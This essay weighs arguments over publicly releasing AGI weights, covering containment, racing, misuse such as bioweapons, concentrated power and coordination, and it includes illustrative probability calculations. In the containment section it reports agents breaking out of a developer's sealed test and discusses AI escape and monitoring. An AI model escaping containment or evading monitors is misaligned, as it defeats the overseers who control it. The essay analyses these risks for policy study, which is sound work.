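If AGI arrives before technical alignment, people may be unable to control it. Eiras and colleagues don't believe anyone could contain such a system, so it would hardly matter whether its weights were public. But they think openness in the years beforehand makes this outcome less likely, for three reasons:

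1. More scientists, from more varied backgrounds, could work on alignment.
2. Outside researchers could discover failures early, and their warnings might delay the creation of an unaligned AGI.
3. The public could use open AGI to watch how closed AGI systems behave.

Once technical alignment exists, the danger comes from whoever controls the system. A closed AGI would serve its owner's goals, whatever they were. An insider might use it for private ends, or a company might put profit before public welfare, as critics say tobacco and drug companies have done. Eiras and colleagues find it "inconceivable" that existing checks on power would survive if only one company or government had AGI. If everyone had it, regulators could use it to supervise companies, and consumers could use it to protect themselves.

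People coordinate badly on climate change, inequality and war. The last, more hopeful step of the argument is that open AGI might help them develop better ways to cooperate and settle conflicts. Eiras and colleagues believe that only this path could guarantee safety, and that closed development is incompatible with it.

### Do copies matter if control fails?

The claim about containment is right in the extreme case. If a system could escape from any computer within a day, it would matter little whether one company or a thousand ran it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives the claim some support, because the agents broke out of a closed developer's sealed test.

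But a system that is hard to control can still be possible to contain. It might escape only if its operator were careless, or only if someone had given it money, tools and a network connection. Each extra operator then adds another chance of a mistake. As an invented example, suppose each operator independently has a 1% chance per month of letting the system escape. A single operator would probably contain it for more than five years, but with 200 operators, the chance of at least one escape in the first month would be 87%.

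The extra time is valuable only if people use it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained that developers might need it because they may be able to build some part of the control mechanism only after the rest of the system exists. His example is a safeguard that takes six more months to design and test. A developer with the only copy could wait for it, but if the weights were public, other people could connect their copies to more tools or train them further during those six months.

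The containment claim therefore gives only weak support for releasing a system before anyone knows how to control it. At best, it shows that release does no additional harm in the worst case. In less extreme cases, release makes more failures possible and leaves less time to prevent them.

### Warnings in a close race

An early warning helps only if someone can act on it, and openness may make that harder. Bostrom defines openness as publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. If all developers have the same methods, they differ mainly in data and computing power, so more of them will be close to the leader. A leader that pauses, or accepts a safeguard that makes its system a hundred times slower, may then lose its lead to a less careful rival. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will continue without adequate safeguards.

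Publishing only the weights helps rivals catch up less than publishing everything does, because the weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model. But they still give rivals a working system to study and build on. Closed developers also race one another, so keeping weights private isn't enough to make a pause possible.

Bostrom also gives a good argument for openness. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of AGI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety, and a firm commitment to openness could give them that assurance. However, the common compromise of publishing models now while reserving the right to stop when they become dangerous isn't a firm commitment, so it can't reassure rivals or the public that nobody will monopolise AGI. The compromise may still be sensible, because openness has smaller drawbacks at an early stage.

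### What alignment research needs

Bostrom agrees that outsiders could help with safety in particular. A developer soon finds out if its system performs badly, but it can deceive itself about safety for much longer, and outsiders may correct that bias. Because safety benefits everyone, outsiders may also have relatively more reason to work on it than on performance. But outsiders with full access can also improve a system's capabilities. Safety research is already fairly open, so more openness might speed up other research more than it speeds up safety research.

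All of these benefits require that many independent researchers have access, but not that everyone does. If the law guaranteed them access, as it could for today's closed models, a thousand laboratories could study an AGI on secure computers without being able to copy the weights elsewhere. Researchers outside those laboratories would still lose the access that an open release would give them.

Developers can also publish safety research, such as a method of controlling an AGI, without releasing the system itself. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

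The third reason, monitoring closed AGI with open AGI, requires an open AGI that people can trust, but this part of the argument concerns the period before anyone knows how to make one. If both systems came from similar code, the monitor might have the same flaw as the system it was monitoring. Monitoring would also require access to what the closed system was doing. Its owner could refuse that access even if the open AGI's weights were public, unless a law gave inspectors access to the owner's records.

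### A system that obeys anyone

The "creators and providers" of a closed system are clear. Once the weights are public, anyone who runs a copy becomes a provider and can retrain the system. Eiras and colleagues welcome this because "different actors can align these to their own interests". A consumer group could align a system to serve its interests against a powerful company, but a terrorist group could align one to its own interests just as closely. The ability to retrain the system would therefore keep power balanced but also widen misuse. Progress in technical alignment would strengthen both effects, since a more dependable system is more useful to each group.

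Eiras and colleagues also quote a broader definition of alignment, which counts any system that harms human well-being as misaligned, even one that obediently helps a user commit mass murder. Under this definition, they couldn't have assumed that a system would stay aligned after release, because users could retrain it. Their narrower definition avoids that problem but doesn't solve misuse.

One part of Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from almost the same assumption, that AI systems do what people want, but arrives at the opposite worry. Killing on a large scale requires both motive and ability. The people able to make a biological weapon are mostly highly trained and have careers to lose, and very few of them want to make one. An AI that guided an ordinary person through the whole process would give the ability to people who already have the motive. He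 expects one of them would eventually use it.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that most such people might never try. They may lack the patience for months of work, or dislike a weapon that could infect them too. He doesn't want to rely on this, because motives change and organised terrorists have shown they can be patient.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* generalises this worry, suggesting that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it first becomes much better at governing itself. In one version, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few willing people could cause the devastation. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* calls these people "the apocalyptic residual" and leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Open AGI would create this danger if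 it could show almost anyone how to make such a technology.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replies that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also fears that planning around very unlikely disasters will lead to bad policy. UK AISI has since measured a rapid rise in models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, but it did not measure damage, so his objection still stands. His objection works better against the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable than against the claim that AGI might make it so.

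Seger and colleagues give reasons to expect that attackers will gain more than defenders from open release as models improve. Publishing the code of ordinary software has mostly helped defenders, but flaws in AI models take more time and money to find and often have no simple fix. However, they think a model too dangerous to publish at first might become safe to publish later, once society can withstand the risks.

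### The danger of concentrated power

Supporters of open release can answer that closed AGI might be worse. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI. Amodei worries even more about established powers using AI to seize control than about destruction by individuals or small groups. He ranks the Chinese government as the greatest threat, but he also lists democracies and AI companies. In the past, a ruler needed many people to carry out orders, and some of them would refuse. A handful of people might be able to command an army of AI-controlled drones without anyone else's cooperation.

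Amodei adds that a balance between several powerful states might not protect their citizens. Each state could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself. This is one of the strongest arguments for open release, though Amodei doesn't use it as one.

His own remedies include legal limits on governments, close scrutiny of AI companies and keeping advanced chips from China. Seger and colleagues would bring more people into decisions about AI. All these measures rely on institutions that a ruler with sole control of AGI might be able to ignore. Published weights would still be available if those institutions failed. Nobody can undo an open release. That is the main objection to it, but it becomes an advantage here because a later government couldn't take the system back.

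However, equal access to the weights doesn't give people equal power. Bostrom points out that if everyone has the same software, the outcome depends more on who has the most computing power. A citizen might run one copy of an AGI while the state runs millions, so public weights would be better at breaking a company's monopoly than at protecting citizens from a government with large data centres. They might even help a small group take control. If AGI were one idea away and needed little hardware, a few people could add the missing idea to the published work and build AGI first.

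The balance also depends on whether the leading developer publishes its best system. Amodei (2026) warns in *Our position on open-weights models* that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. Open models from other developers would restrain its owner only if they were nearly as good. Even a lag of several months, as in 2026, might be too long if each generation of AI helped build the next and the leader's advantage kept growing.

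Finally, a balance between AI systems might not keep people safe. Bostrom notes that competition among large numbers of modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. If people lost control of the systems, they might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to a stronger state. Open development could make control more likely to fail across many systems, because developers who use the same code may copy the same flaw.

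The risk of concentrated power is therefore a strong argument against leaving AGI with one owner, but a weaker argument for giving it to everyone. Several governments, companies and public bodies could each hold the system and monitor the others, while everyone else used it through their services. That arrangement would fail if the holders colluded against the public, which supporters of open release have good reason to fear.

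### Better coordination

Eiras and colleagues don't explain how open AGI would help societies coordinate, and they accept that the technology is far beyond present alignment research. One possibility is an AI mediator, which rival governments might trust more if each could examine its weights to check that it wasn't secretly favouring the other side. But the governments could share the weights with each other without making them public.

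Openness could also make coordination harder, because an agreement is easier to reach among a few holders of AGI than among many. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single coordinated decision-making body at the top. It could be a tyranny, but it could also reflect the wishes of many people. If some future technology made attack much easier than defence, it might take coordination on that scale to prevent a disaster. He thinks openness makes both a singleton and a monopoly less likely, and tentatively judges that the first effect raises existential risk more than the second lowers it. Someone who thinks a singleton would probably be a tyranny should reach the opposite conclusion.

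### Manipulation, dependence and other lesser harms

Eiras and colleagues also list eleven risks of AGI that don't threaten humanity's existence. They think open and closed systems share four of these: cultural homogenisation, weaker social ties, mass unemployment and inequality. They expect closed AGI to worsen the other seven: cultural bias, social manipulation, mental illness, declining mental skills, loss of intimacy, loss of autonomy and "neo-feudalism", in which the largest companies gain lasting control of the economy.

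Their main reason is that a few large companies would have a profit motive to make people dependent on their products and to hide the harm. Open AGI would let researchers study these effects and let users choose or build systems that serve them better.

This argument is convincing for cultural bias, because a community that has the weights can adapt a system trained mainly for richer markets. It is partly convincing for neo-feudalism. Competing hosts could keep prices down, but open weights don't supply capital or infrastructure, which Eiras and colleagues themselves list among the largest companies' advantages.

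The argument is weakest for manipulation, mental illness and loss of intimacy. A company that wanted lonely customers to depend on an artificial companion could build one from an open-weight model, and would have the same incentives as a closed developer. Open weights would also let a manipulator run a highly persuasive system that no provider was monitoring. The harm comes mostly from the business model and the lack of oversight. A government could address both by regulating companion and persuasion services, whether their models are open or closed.

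Eiras and colleagues are more careful about mass unemployment. They mention that an open, competitive market might create more new jobs, but consider this too speculative to count in favour of openness. Several of their claims about the other seven risks deserve the same caution, since nobody has observed how people would live with AGI, whether open or closed.

### A million holders or three controllers

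A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake in the choice between spreading AGI and concentrating it. Suppose that a million people and organisations hold a published system, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a catastrophic attack over some period. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attempt is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Now suppose that only three organisations control the system, and that each has a 5% chance of abusing it to seize power in the same period. The chance that at least one does so is:

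1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Each controller is 50,000 times as likely to do wrong as each holder, yet the million holders are more dangerous as a group. Amodei fears that small risks add up in this way across millions of people. But if defences stop 99.9% of the holders' attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 0.1%, far below the 14% for the three controllers.

| Share of attempts that defences stop | Chance that at least one attack succeeds |
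|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 85% | 14% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

On these numbers, spreading the system is safer than concentrating it only if defences stop more than about 85% of attempts. With ten million holders, the threshold rises to about 98.5%. The verdict therefore depends heavily on how strong the defences are, which also differs between fields, and some are still weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order DNA filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. An attacker would have to overcome other obstacles, so the study doesn't show what share of attacks would succeed. But it would be rash to assume that defences in biology are anywhere near 99.9% effective.

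Even if the starting numbers are right, the calculation may understate the risk because it assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. All the holders have the same system, so if one found a way around a defence and shared it, the others could use it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone finds a method that defeats the defences completely, and that the defences otherwise stop 99.9% of attempts. The chance of a successful attack is then about 6.4%, or 64 times as high as before.

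The calculation also assumes that open release removes the danger from the three controllers, but they would still have their data centres. If release only halved each one's chance of seizing power, to 2.5%, the total risk with open release would be about 7.4% with defences that stop 99.9% of attempts and about 16% with defences that stop 90%. Release would then be safer only if defences stopped more than about 92% of attempts. However, the 14% estimate for closed AGI is too low, because it leaves out customers who misuse the system and thieves who steal it.

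The release may itself affect how well defenders can stop attacks. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports the argument that good people can use open models to defend themselves. Amodei agrees that only comparably powerful AI could counter a state equipped with AI. Defenders might stop a larger share of attacks if public weights let many more of them improve their protection. They could get much of the same help through a closed service, but only while its owner allowed it.

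The two outcomes aren't equally bad either. An attack might kill millions of people and still leave a society able to recover, while a tyranny supported by AGI might never end. Someone who considered such a tyranny ten times as bad as an attack, and thought release would prevent it, should prefer release even without defences. But if she thought an attack could end civilisation, she might demand defences much better than 99.9%.

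Nobody can measure the one-in-a-million chance or the 5%, because both depend on how people would behave with a technology that doesn't exist. Researchers can at least test some defences before a release, for example by placing suspicious orders with DNA suppliers. This favours waiting, as Seger and colleagues advise, until society can withstand the system's misuse. But waiting could be as irreversible as publishing the weights, because the three controllers could use the delay to seize power and then make sure nobody ever published the system.
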